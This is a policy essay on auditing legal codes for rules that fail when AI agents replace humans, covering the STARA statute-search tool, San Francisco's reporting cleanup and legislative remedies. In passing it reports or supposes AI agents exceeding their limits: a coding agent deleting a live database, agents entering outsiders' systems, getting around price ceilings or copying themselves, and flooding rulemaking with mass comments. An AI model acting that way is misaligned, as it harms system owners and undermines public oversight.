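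In its comment, Americans for Prosperity (2025), a free-market campaign group, complains in general terms about outdated rules and asks for a temporary federal moratorium on new AI regulation. It names no existing provision that assumes a human actor.

Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, come much closer to what an audit needs. They call for a "systematic audit" of federal rules that assume a human actor, and they cite specific sections. Aviation rules, for example, require a pilot to carry a certificate, show it to an inspector on request and hold a medical certificate. They call these requirements sensible for humans but "absurd" for software, which has no heart to examine and can't get drunk. They would replace such rules with performance standards, such as requiring proof that a car can keep its lane and avoid obstacles.

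A test of how well the software flies would replace the medical certificate well enough. But a pilot's certificate also gives the inspector a named person to question and the regulator a credential to revoke. The test provides neither, so an auditor would still have to find out who is responsible for the flight.

The civil-liberties group EPIC asked OSTP to withdraw the request. EPIC's *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* argues that existing laws protect the people whom AI affects, and that OSTP asked which laws hinder AI but not where protection is missing. It also argues that if legislators passed a law without considering AI, that is a reason for fuller protection.

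OSTP had said that complete deregulation would not deliver AI's benefits, and one of its questions asked how to change rules "while preserving regulatory objectives". EPIC is still right about the effect of the questions, because they didn't invite respondents to list the protections that lapse when an agent replaces a person. But EPIC didn't list them either. It described harms from AI in housing, employment and other areas without naming the statutory provisions that had stopped working. Four comments can't represent all 793, but they show why an open call tends to produce a list of obstacles: companies know what each obstacle costs them, while the people a rule protects seldom know which provision protects them.

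### What OSTP did with the answers

OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that his office was working with industry and the public to relieve innovators of undue burdens. In his opening statement, he cited the request for information as progress but named no provision that the government had changed because of it (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026).

The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the plan's 103 recommendations against the public record as of 27 August. It credits the request with "initiating the promised review" but reports no list of provisions or other result. Agencies may have used the comments without saying so. For example, NHTSA proposed changes to the brake standard in 2026, as some commenters had wanted, but it had been working on that standard for years.

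The administration's more visible steps concerned state laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a process to identify state AI policies that the administration might challenge, and the Department of Justice formed a task force the next month to bring the cases. Those policies explicitly address AI, so challenging them does not change older laws whose drafters had only humans in mind.

### Reading a code with a language model

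A computer search does not depend on who chooses to respond. People have searched statutes by keyword for decades, but a keyword search misses any provision that expresses the same idea in other words. In 1982 the US Department of Justice tried to count federal crimes and, after two years, had only an estimate of about 3,000. A later count relied on searches for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", so its result depended on how each drafter had worded the penalty.

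Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, built a system at Stanford University to do better. The Statutory Research Assistant, or STARA, uses a language model to find every provision in a code that fits a description. It works in four stages:

1. It splits the code into its smallest numbered parts and regroups them into passages of about 1,000 words. In the team's trials, passages under 100 words often lacked context and those over 2,000 were too complex for the model.
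2. It adds to each passage the headings above it, the definitions that apply to it, and the beginning or end of any sentence that the numbering has broken up. A definition may be many pages away from the provision it controls.
3. The user describes what to look for, and a model turns the description into detailed criteria. A broad keyword filter, which the user can switch off, then picks out several thousand candidates.
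4. The model compares each candidate with the criteria, accepts or rejects it, gives its reasons, and extracts details such as the penalty for a crime.

Two measures describe how well such a search works. Precision is the share of the results that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant provisions that the search finds:

precision = relevant provisions found ÷ all provisions found

recall = relevant provisions found ÷ all relevant provisions in the code

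Suppose a legal code contains 200 provisions that assume a human actor. A search returns 180 provisions, and 150 of them do assume one. Its precision is 150 out of 180, or 83 percent, and its recall is 150 out of 200, or 75 percent. Recall matters more for an audit, because an auditor can remove the 30 false alarms by reading the results, but the results don't show the 50 provisions that the search missed.

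Surani and colleagues tested STARA on three subjects for which people had already compiled lists:

| Subject | Already known | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Reports that agencies owe Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

The new finds are impressive, but recall is harder to judge because nobody knows how many federal crimes there are. The team instead measured recall against the provisions that earlier searchers had found. The earlier list of crimes came from a search for standard phrases, so it may contain mostly the crimes that are easiest to recognise. Surani and colleagues acknowledge that STARA, which also filters by keyword, could miss some of the same provisions the earlier searchers missed. The precision figures come from checking 50 results for each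 subject.

The model was much better at finding a provision than at reporting what it contained. STARA correctly and completely extracted the forbidden conduct, the seriousness of the offence and the penalty from 76 percent of the 50 criminal provisions the team checked. Without the added definitions and context, the figure was 28 percent, although recall was still 99 percent. These tests used Llama 3.3, and newer models would probably do better.

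### San Francisco's reporting duties

STARA had its first large practical test in San Francisco. A civil grand jury had found that the city had no central list of its commissions, as Stanford HAI and RegLab (2025) recount, and voters had told the city to simplify them. Two city employees searched part of the code by hand for about two hours. One found 21 of the 35 known bodies there, and the other found 30. STARA searched the whole municipal code and more than 15,000 resolutions in 20 minutes, at a computing cost of less than a dollar.

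The city then looked for laws that require its departments to write reports. According to Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, this began when one department asked for help with its reporting rules, and the City Attorney's Office extended the search to the whole government. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025) states that STARA found 528 reporting duties, 488 of which the city could readily amend. Lawyers reviewed them with the departments and proposed deleting 140 and changing 34. One law still required a report every two years on the placement of newspaper racks, although the city had removed all of the racks.

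In July 2026, the Board of Supervisors voted seven to four to pass a 362-page ordinance that grew out of this work. Mission Local (2026) reports that the ordinance reduced audits of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. One supervisor objected that the yearly audit was crucial to civil liberties. In the two weeks before the vote, the board restored other duties, including a requirement that the police and the district attorney share data on domestic violence.

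The search doesn't seem to have caused the dispute. STARA could find a duty to report, but people had to judge whether the report was worth keeping. Like OSTP, the lawyers had asked those who bore the burden, in this case the departments that wrote the reports. In its review of written-form rules, Germany had let states, local authorities and associations comment on each provision before parliament saw the bill, which took longer but brought out such objections earlier.

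The search was so fast that it produced more changes than the supervisors could easily follow. The board's clerk called the ordinance a "deviation from the norm". Supervisor Myrna Melgar said she had relied on Anthropic's Claude to understand the changes, and she voted against the ordinance although she agreed with its substance.

Virginia has used AI to review its regulations too. In July 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered that an AI tool scan them and the state's guidance documents for text that contradicts a statute, repeats another rule or could be shorter. These checks might miss a regulation that assumes a human driver or signatory.

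### A harder test on state law

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested STARA and two commercial products on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a state can take overpaid food stamps out of a person's unemployment benefit. The correct answers came from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor take more than six months to compile each year.

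STARA answered 83 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 64 percent for Lexis+ AI and 58 percent for Westlaw AI. Westlaw AI found 91 percent of the relevant provisions, but half of its positive answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI's positive answers were correct more often, but it found only 29 percent of the relevant provisions. It also gave different answers to 12 of 24 questions depending on whether the researchers asked about all the states together or three at a time.

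STARA gave 181 positive answers that contradicted the government's tables. When Afane and colleagues read the statutes, they found that STARA was right in 135 of these cases and the tables had left the provision out. Counting those as correct raises STARA's accuracy to 92 percent. They did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way across the whole test, so the 92 percent isn't comparable with those tools' 64 and 58 percent. Some of the people who ran the test also helped develop STARA. Still, the omissions are a useful warning against treating a list compiled by experts as complete.

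STARA's real errors included 69 missed provisions. About a third of these came from only two questions, on subjects that states word in very different ways. The keyword filter had removed some of the relevant provisions before the model could read them. STARA missed others because it searched only statutes and the state had put its rule in a regulation. An audit for AI agents could make the same mistake with the certifications that company executives sign. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires them, but the ban on letting someone else sign under a power of attorney is in the regulator's rules.

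Results from one legal code may not carry over to another. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025), an earlier test of general-purpose models on the same subject, combined precision and recall into a single score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.81 on Arkansas's code and 0.52 on Virginia's.

### Assumptions that no word gives away

According to RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, STARA can now search the US Code, federal regulations and the statutes of all 50 states. An auditor could ask it to find every provision that assumes a human actor, but this is much harder than the requests in the tests.

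A signature requirement nearly always uses some form of the word "sign", so German officials could find thousands of form requirements by searching for a handful of terms. Crimes and reporting duties vary more in their wording, but their text still includes a penalty or a requirement to report. A provision that assumes a human actor may contain no comparable wording to search for. Searching for "person" helps little, because the word appears throughout every code and usually includes companies. Searching for "driver" or "hand" would miss the trucking rule on crashes with "disabling damage".

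The auditor could skip the keyword filter and have the model read every provision. This would cost more, but the cost should rarely be prohibitive. The model would need more specific instructions than "find human assumptions". It would have to consider a particular kind of agent doing what the provision describes, and work out whether the provision would block the agent, leave a duty with nobody, lose its purpose or become unclear. The answer depends on the agent, just as the results of the vehicle-standards review depended on which cars the reviewers imagined.

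*LegalMALR* (2026), a system for finding Chinese statutes, was tested on questions from ordinary people who describe a problem without knowing the legal terms. It has to find statutes that state a legal concept missing from the question. An auditor looking for provisions that assume a human actor has the opposite problem, because the auditor knows the concept but the statute doesn't state it.

Sometimes the reason for a rule isn't in the code. NHTSA explained the purpose of the gear display in a separate notice, which a model could read along with the standard. But the point about first responders and the brake pedal came from a public comment. An open call can bring in this kind of knowledge, which a search of the text would miss.

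None of these tests measured a model's recall for provisions that assume a human actor, so the 99 percent recall for federal crimes is weak evidence of how an audit for AI agents would perform.

Someone has to check the model's account of each provision against the text. In the unemployment test, STARA misinterpreted a Michigan law that lets the state share information about food stamps as a law that lets it deduct them from benefits. It also reported a Michigan formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000, because the old text is still in the code. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, the top five search results usually included the right provision (93 percent recall), but the citations the models then chose were accurate only 73 percent of the time.

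Even an accurate summary of a statute can omit the words that assume a human actor. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual undo an error made in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". A fair summary might say that customers can undo mistakes they make when buying from an automated shop. That summary leaves out "individual" and "of another person", the words that may deny the right to a customer whose own AI agent placed the order.

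## A step-by-step audit for AI agents

No government appears to have audited a whole legal code for provisions that fail when an AI agent acts, but the earlier reviews used most of the necessary steps separately. The procedure below combines those reviews' methods, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Fix a short list of agent types. The Volpe Center did the equivalent when it invented vehicle concepts to compare with the safety standards.
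2. Choose the body of law. The National Academies audit covered regulations as well as statutes.
3. Scan for words that name or imply a human, as Volpe did for drivers and German officials did for signatures.
4. Test provisions against each agent type. Perlman and colleagues did this for trucks.
5. Classify each pair of provision and agent type. The IMO sorted treaty provisions in this way for each degree of autonomy.
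6. Record what purpose the human served. German ministries had to do this before deciding whether to keep a written form.
7. Rank the failures by harm and likelihood. Germany ranked its provisions by the number of cases they applied to.
8. Assign a repair and an owner. The IMO's second stage was to choose a remedy.
9. Repeat when agents change. The precedent here is weak: Perlman and colleagues reread part of the trucking rules because the law had changed, not because the trucks had.

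### Choosing the agents

Four types are enough to start with:

- A drafting agent does its research and writing alone, but a person approves each result before it takes effect.
- A limited agent acts without approval inside limits that its principal has set and software enforces, such as a price ceiling or a list of permitted systems.
- An open-ended agent receives a goal and chooses how to reach it.
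- An ownerless agent has no principal that anyone can identify.

Kolt describes an extreme case of the open-ended type, in which a start-up founder uses a team of AI agents instead of hiring staff. After the founder's first instructions, the agents work without human oversight and report back. Someone could still sue the founder, but it may be hard to hold the founder liable for what the agents did.

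The ownerless type is worth including even if it seems far-fetched. Blycha and colleagues' definition of an AI agent includes agents created by other agents, and copies that agents make of themselves. They cite Anthropic research from October 2026 suggesting that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. They also point out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to log in, but not who is legally responsible for it. An agent can therefore be ownerless for practical purposes even while somebody is paying to run it. Perlman and colleagues also included trucks that they didn't consider likely, or even possible under the rules of the time, and these trucks raised some of the most serious problems.

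This list shares a weakness with the IMO's degrees of autonomy. It combines two questions, both how much a person approves and whether anyone can find the principal. Separating them would be more exact but nearly double the work. The types also describe how people use an agent, so the same software can be a drafting agent for one task and an open-ended agent for the next.

### Choosing and scanning the law

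Statutes are only part of the law that may apply to an agent. A regulation may forbid what the statute seems to allow, a form may have a field for the applicant's date of birth, and a court rule may require a party to attend in person. The auditor should download all of these sources on one date and keep that copy, so that all reviewers read the same text.

The scan should start with definitions. Terms such as "driver", "operator" and "due care" can appear hundreds or thousands of times in a state's vehicle code, according to the National Academies' *Developing the Autonomous Vehicle Action Plan*. One decision about a definition may therefore settle many entries on the list.

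The same guide lists questions to ask as well as words to look for. One is whether an operator has to be human, which a law may imply indirectly, for example by requiring fingerprints for a licence. Others are whether the operator must be present, be attentive or "see" the road, and whether there can be two operators at once. Most of these questions apply to AI agents with little change. An auditor might ask whether an applicant needs a date of birth, whether a record-keeper must remember something, or whether two people can share a duty when one of them only supervises.

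The scan should also cover words that describe mental states, which occur even in new laws about AI. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, for example, bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative" techniques. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), which examines the Act's wording for assumptions about minds, objects that this phrase treats the software as a strategic actor, and concludes that the kind of system the Act describes does not exist. That conclusion goes too far, because a court could read "purposefully" as referring to what the system was built or used to do. But a court might not read it that way, so an auditor should flag the word.

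Reviewers should flag anything doubtful at this stage, as both the truck and state-code reviewers did.

### Testing each provision

A word scan misses unstated assumptions, so a reader also has to go through the provisions that contain no suspicious words. A language model can do a first reading, though nobody has measured how well models find unstated assumptions. For each agent type, the reader imagines the agent doing what the provision describes and decides whether the provision still works or fails in one of the four ways.

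Perlman and colleagues recorded their main findings in a grid, with "yes", "no" or "depends" for each truck concept. In the grid, the rule on "disabling damage" is a problem only for trucks with nobody on board. For driver training and licensing, the answer was "depends" wherever a human no longer drove, because it depended on who counted as the driver. It helps to mark such provisions separately, since a single interpretation might settle all of them.

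This test still starts from provisions that exist. The National Academies' guide warns that the absence of law can be as serious a problem as a bad provision, or worse. To find gaps, the auditor can start from the agent's task and ask how the law checks a human who performs it. The law may require an exam, an oath or a licence that a regulator can take away. If nothing comparable applies to the agent, the auditor should add the gap to the list, even with no provision to attach it to.

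### From a list of failures to a plan

Before anyone redrafts a provision that has failed, the auditor should find out what the human was there for, because the requirement may not need to apply to the agent at all. NHTSA raised this possibility for driverless cars in 2018. A requirement often has more than one purpose, and the people who rely on it may know of one that its drafters never wrote down. If nobody knows the purpose, the auditor should record that instead of guessing.

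The ranking then sets the order of work. The National Academies' *Implications of Connected and Automated Driving Systems, Vol. 3* (2018) sorted 23 recommendations by when states should act, and put nearly half of them in 2018 to 2020 because many manufacturers planned to deploy their vehicles then. One of these early recommendations was to address the possibility that vehicle codes regulate only licensed human drivers, which would leave driverless cars outside the law's control.

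Manufacturers' target dates were a reasonable guide to likelihood, though some proved optimistic. For AI agents there may be no such dates. Blycha and colleagues believe that people inside most organisations already use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge, so a survey of directors would understate the use. An auditor should also consider whether anyone would notice the failure. An undetected failure can do harm for years, so it should rank higher than its known cases suggest.

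Each entry must then be assigned to an institution with the legal power to change the provision. In their guide, the National Academies tell states to identify which institution can amend each provision and whether the change requires a statute, a regulation or only an interpretation. The legislature usually has to amend a detailed statute itself, because the text leaves the regulator little room to interpret. One bill can sometimes address many entries. In *Legislative Shout Outs to Georgia and Virginia*, Smith (2017) praised a Georgia bill that applied various existing provisions to automated driving and made the manufacturer the vehicle's sole driver while the system operated it.

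The audit also needs a date or an event that will reopen it, such as the arrival of a new type of agent or the failure of a limit on existing agents. For example, if companies find that their limited agents regularly get around price ceilings, the audit's entries for limited agents are no longer reliable.

### Six provisions in the grid

The table applies the procedure to six real provisions. "Blocks" means the provision prevents the agent's act, "nobody" means no one bears the duty or liability, and "form only" means the act can meet the provision's wording without serving its purpose.

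| Provision | What the human is for | Drafting | Limited | Open-ended | Ownerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's certification (Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 302) | Checking the accounts and answering for them | Form only | Blocks | Blocks | Does not arise |
| Suspicious-transaction report (UK Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, section 330) | Noticing something odd and reporting it | Works | Unclear | Unclear | Nobody |
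| Unauthorised access (UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 1) | Knowing that the access is forbidden | Works | Works | Nobody | Nobody |
| Witnessed will (Wills Act 1837, section 9) | Noticing pressure and giving evidence later | Form only | Unclear | Unclear | Does not arise |
| Consumer's right to correct an error (Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 10) | Making the kind of slip that deserves a second chance | Works | Unclear | Unclear | Does not arise |
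| Public comment (US Administrative Procedure Act, section 553) | Having an interest in the rule and taking the trouble to write | Works | Works | Form only | Unclear |

Courts might disagree with several of these entries. They are first judgements for a second reviewer to challenge.

Under section 330, people in regulated businesses such as banks commit an offence if they fail to report money laundering that they know of, suspect or have reasonable grounds to suspect. The information must have come to them in the course of the business. A drafting agent causes little difficulty, because a person reads the alert and decides whether to report it. But if a limited agent screens payments and closes most alerts itself, it's unclear whether the information in a closed alert came to anyone. A prosecutor could argue that it came to the bank, which is a legal person. If an ownerless agent ran the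 payment service, there would be no bank to prosecute.

The offence of unauthorised access works for a limited agent because the principal chose the permitted systems, so a court can ask what the principal knew about them. An open-ended agent, however, chooses its own route and may enter a system that no person had thought about.

The agent that drafts the will is a problem because it may have persuaded the testator to change the will while helping to write it, and the witnesses would have no way to notice. The other entries are unclear because the Act doesn't settle whether a program can be a witness. A court would probably reject a program as a witness, but by then the testator would be dead and unable to sign the will again.

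Two of the six provisions fail for a drafting agent, four for a limited agent and all six for an open-ended one. The choice of agent types can therefore greatly affect the result, as the choice of vehicle concepts did for Volpe. An auditor who considered only assistants that wait for approval would report that most of these provisions were fine. The six are examples with known difficulties, so these proportions don't describe the law in general.

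The access offence should probably rank highest. Agents have already entered outsiders' systems, the harm can be serious, and the victim may not find out for months. The rule on witnessing wills can wait longer, since few people have a reason to use a software witness while electronic wills may not be valid.

### Public comment and human pace

The public comment procedure makes an assumption that a search for words that refer to humans can't find. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, section 553 requires many federal agencies to give notice of a proposed rule, take comments from the public, and respond to all the significant ones when they issue the final rule. The right to comment belongs to "interested persons", which includes companies. The section doesn't limit how many comments a person may send, because writing a thoughtful letter used to take an hour or so.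 That effort kept the numbers manageable and made a large number of different letters a sign of real public concern.

An AI agent can write thousands of different letters in an evening. In 2025 an air quality agency in Southern California proposed a rule encouraging people to buy heat pumps instead of gas heaters, and received 20,000 comments opposing it. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) reports that the agency doubted whether the comments were authentic. The agency's own executive director had received an email thanking him for his "opposition".

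Agencies have long received large numbers of comments, most of which do not need separate answers. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* explains that agencies use software to group comments with similar wording, but that more varied comments will strain these tools. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments and has five readers who each get through 100 a day. If 19,000 are copies of one letter, the staff have about 1,000 texts to read, which takes two days. If an AI agent has reworded every copy so that the software can't match them, the staff have to read all 20,000, which takes 40 days.

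A proposed US tax rule on digital assets drew more than 44,000 comments in 2023, according to CFO Brew. In July 2026 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that AI-generated comments were already making it harder for the Internal Revenue Service to identify duplicates, and that the agency had no policy for dealing with them.

One proposed fix is to check whether the actor is human. The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Higgins of Louisiana, would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" whether a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments where practicable, and could publish one sample with a count instead of every copy.

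The verification would catch an agent that submits comments by itself, but not a person who pastes in 50 letters that an agent wrote. The bill separately defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes mainly from software, and leaves each agency to adopt a policy on such comments. Its definition of a mass comment covers only identical or "substantively identical" submissions, so an agent that made a different argument in each letter might avoid the label. An agency that rejected every comment sent by software would also exclude people who need an agent's help to take part. The purpose of the procedure suggests judging some comments by the information they contain. A fact the agency didn't know is useful even if it comes from an AI-written letter, but the letter is poor evidence of how many people care.

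Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether commenters support a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments. One AI agent could therefore write a comment and another could file it under "opposed" without any official considering the argument.

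Many other procedures depend on human effort to limit their use, including requests for public records, appeals against parking fines and complaints to a regulator. For every provision, it also helps to ask what would happen if one person used it 10,000 times in a day.

### Estimating what the audit missed

A random sample of the provisions an audit rejected can show how many it missed, which the audit's results alone can't. In a hypothetical example, a code has 5,000 sections. The scan and first reading flag 600, and closer review confirms that 400 of those fail for at least one agent type. Precision is therefore 400 out of 600, or 67 percent.

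That leaves 4,400 unflagged sections. The auditors pick a tenth of them at random, 440 sections, and read each one as carefully as if it had been on the list. They find 11 that fail. If the sample is typical, the unflagged sections contain about ten times as many, or 110:

recall ≈ 400 ÷ (400 + 110) = 78 percent

Because readers found only 11 failures in the sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the number missed is wide, from about 55 to 195, which puts recall between 67 and 88 percent. The estimate also assumes that the readers catch every failure in the sample. If they catch only four in five, the sample contains about 14, and recall falls to roughly 74 percent.

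Unlike a comparison of two readers' lists, a random sample includes obscure provisions in proportion to their number, although the readers still have to recognise them. Auditors can sample only if they record what they rejected. The National Academies team kept such a record and posted online the provisions it had examined closely and decided to leave alone, along with its notes.

The auditors can also use the 11 new failures to find others. If seven are in court rules about attendance, for example, the auditors should search all the court rules again for the same assumption. They then need a fresh sample to re-estimate recall, because they have used the first one to improve the search.

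### Agreement between reviewers

In double coding, two reviewers independently classify the same provisions to test whether the instructions are clear enough for different people to apply in the same way. The state-code audit didn't include this test. That omission would be hard to defend if legislators were to amend the law based on the results.

Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two reviewers each judge whether 200 provisions fail for an open-ended agent. Both say that 60 fail, both say that 110 work, and they disagree about 30. They agree on 170 of the 200, or 85 percent. But each reviewer marked 75 provisions as failing, and two people who marked that many at random would still agree about 53 percent of the time. A measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

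kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53), or about 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.68 is substantial agreement, but a third person still needs to decide the 30 disagreements.

If the reviewers disagree about whether a shopper can undo an agent's mistake, the statute is probably unclear, and they should record that. If they disagree because one of them thought a limited agent could change its own limits, the instructions need rewriting. High agreement doesn't prove that either reviewer is right, especially if both are runs of the same language model, because they may make the same mistakes.

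### Cost, control and the search for obstacles

A language model can do the first pass cheaply, so most of the cost is people's time. If a reviewer takes 20 minutes to test one provision against four agent types, two reviewers would need a combined 400 hours for the 600 flagged sections in the example, and almost 300 more for the sample of 440. The sample turns up only 11 failures, but without it nobody would know about the other hundred or so. A manager under pressure will be tempted to cut it, because it takes nearly three quarters as long as the main list and finds so few.

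The total of 700 hours is less than half a year's work for one lawyer. It doesn't include finding out what each provision was for or repairing it, which may take far longer. The main reason to start early, given in the National Academies audit, is that an inventory lets governments avoid emergency action and gives them more time to decide what to change.

A ministry knows its own rules best, but may not want to report that one of them has stopped working. Companies have little reason to mention a duty that no longer binds them. A law commission is more independent but can't amend the law. Splitting the work among several bodies can also produce inconsistent answers. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists separate results from three committees, and in the safety review alone, the same themes, such as watchkeeping and firefighting, came up in several treaties.

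A sensible division of work would have an independent body specify the agent types, run the scan and check the samples, while the ministries explain the provisions' purposes and propose repairs. The people a provision protects should be able to comment on its entry before the entry is closed. For the six provisions in the table, these people include investors, fraud investigators and the families of people who make wills.

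The auditor also has to decide what counts as a problem. An auditor who looked only for obstacles to AI use would find only two of the 15 failures in the table. Both are blocks created by the ban on letting anyone else sign an officer's certification, and the auditor would list that ban as a barrier even though it exists to make the officer answer for the accounts. An auditor who looked only for lost protections would miss the blocks, and might leave in place a rule requiring a brake pedal in a car where nobody can use it. The auditor can avoid both mistakes by recording every type of failure first and then judging whether each block is worth keeping.

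## Interpreting, amending or replacing the provisions an audit finds

Once an audit has listed the provisions that fail, someone has to decide whether to reinterpret, waive, amend or replace each one, or leave it alone.

### The argument for leaving the law alone

The argument for doing nothing has three premises:

1. Most laws are technology-neutral, meaning that they regulate conduct or harm whatever tool someone uses.
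2. Where the wording leaves a doubt, courts adapt it to new facts case by case.
3. Legislators who act early write guesses about a new technology into statutes, and wrong guesses are hard to remove.

If all three hold, legislators should wait until courts have shown which provisions really fail.

The best current evidence of neutrality is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which concludes that existing English law can largely deal with AI harms. But it covers only non-deliberate harms under private law, where judges made many of the rules and can stretch words like "reasonable". A law can also be neutral about tools without being neutral about who uses them. The law of fraud, for example, applies whether a person lies by letter or by email, but an AI agent can replace the person as well as the letter.

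Courts have less room to adapt criminal law. Judges usually resolve real doubt about what an offence covers in the defendant's favour, because people should be able to find out in advance what counts as a crime. In *McBoyle v United States* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had moved a stolen aeroplane between states, because it read "vehicle" in the statute to mean something that runs on land. Congress added aircraft to the statute in 1945. Under the Computer Misuse Act, a court would have similar trouble treating the information in an AI agent's log as something its user knew.

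Courts also can't rule until someone brings a case. The trades in *Quoine* took place in April 2017. The final ruling came almost three years later, and its reasoning covers only deterministic programs. Some failures will never produce a case, because the person who lost out doesn't know it or has nobody to sue.

The worry that early rules will guess wrong is better founded. Germany's first substitutes for handwritten signatures, for example, required technology that many people didn't have. But an old statute can contain a bad guess too. The American brake standard assumes that every vehicle will have a human driver, and leaving the standard alone kept that assumption in place for three decades. Legislators can reduce the risk of a bad guess by making new rules easy to revise.

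Waiting therefore makes sense for flexible standards such as reasonable care, but less so for criminal offences, statutes that specify an individual, and duties that now fall on nobody.

### Interpretation and waivers

Official interpretation is the quickest remedy and suits provisions that are merely unclear. The UKJT took less than six months from opening its consultation to publishing its statement. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that the statement is not law, but that English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. But an interpreter can only choose among meanings that the words allow. For example, NHTSA could treat software as a driver, but it could not read "foot control" to mean a brake without a pedal.

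A waiver lifts a rule for a particular company or product, usually with conditions. Britain is using waivers for driverless taxis, which can operate under a government permit instead of the ordinary taxi and private hire licensing laws. Transport for London licenses ordinary taxis but can only give or refuse consent to these permits (London Assembly Transport Committee, *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026).

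Such a waiver can remove more than its drafters intended. The committee found that the vehicles on trial were not wheelchair accessible and would have no driver to help older or disabled passengers. It also heard no convincing plan for helping a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill. A taxi driver can notice such problems and respond, but a driverless service needs a permit condition or another rule that makes someone responsible for them. As of October 2026, Transport for London had not said when it would publish its guidance on consent, although companies hoped to start carrying passengers that year.

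### General clauses and California's AB 316

A legislature could enact a deeming clause that treats whatever software does as done by its user. UNCITRAL's attribution rule does roughly this for contracts. A clause covering a whole legal code would assign many duties that now fall on nobody, but it would also make a passenger guilty of speeding whenever a self-driving car went too fast. It would also let a finance chief claim to have reviewed accounts that only an agent had read. The clause wouldn't supply a mental element, so a company whose agent lied to investors might still lack the knowledge that the offence requires.

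California chose a much narrower general clause. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, applies to civil claims against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. These defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

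The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant was known to have won with this argument, and cited Air Canada, which had tried a similar one and lost. Supporters didn't want to wait decades for courts to settle the point. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system worked. According to a later analysis of *AB 316*, the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it affected.

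If a car rental business sued in California over the live database that a coding agent deleted at PocketOS, AB 316 would bar the defendants from arguing that the agent acted autonomously. But each could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that another company should have kept the access token out of the agent's reach. The business would still have to prove its whole case. AB 316 saves time by removing a bad argument early, but a defendant can present much of the same argument as a claim about foreseeability.

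### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* combines a deeming clause with detailed amendments and a new licensing scheme. It divides the human driver's responsibilities among several people and companies:

| Who | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| User-in-charge, an individual in the vehicle who could take control but isn't controlling it | Being fit to drive, and taking over in time when the vehicle asks |
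| Authorised self-driving entity, normally a company | Keeping the vehicle able to drive itself safely and legally |
| Licensed operator, for journeys without a user-in-charge | Detecting problems during the journey and responding to them |
| Nominated individual, if regulations require one | The information that the company must give the government |

Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver for the purposes of every enactment, so Parliament didn't have to amend each rule that mentions a driver. Under the same section, this does not make the user responsible for what the vehicle does. Section 47 protects the user from prosecution for the way the vehicle is driven. A drunk user-in-charge still commits an offence, because the protection doesn't cover the user's own condition.

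The protection also ends if the vehicle prompts the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. It returns if the user hasn't responded and the vehicle then fails to meet its authorisation's requirement to deal with that safely. Users remain liable for unpaid tolls, for where they leave the vehicle, and for tampering with it so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

The UK Parliament also avoided the problem of proving what a company knew by making it an offence for a company to give the government false information relevant to safety, whether or not it knew the information was false. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. If it commits the offence, the nominated individual is guilty too, unless that person took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. Nobody can be nominated without their consent. The maximum sentence is five years, or 14 if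 accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured someone.

Other sections amend older provisions one at a time. Software now counts as part of a vehicle's "mechanism" in the offence of tampering, and installing software counts as fitting a part. A new offence covers using a vehicle that has neither a person able to control it nor a licensed operator overseeing it. This method misses any provision that nobody has found, and it gives drafters more chances to make a mistake. For example, one of the new offences, as enacted, applies to a vehicle that causes "serous injury", a misspelling of "serious injury".

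Section 47 has not protected anyone yet, because the government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The minister responsible told Parliament in June that it would receive the statement in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). CMS expects the scheme to be fully implemented in the second half of that year, more than three years after the Act passed (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

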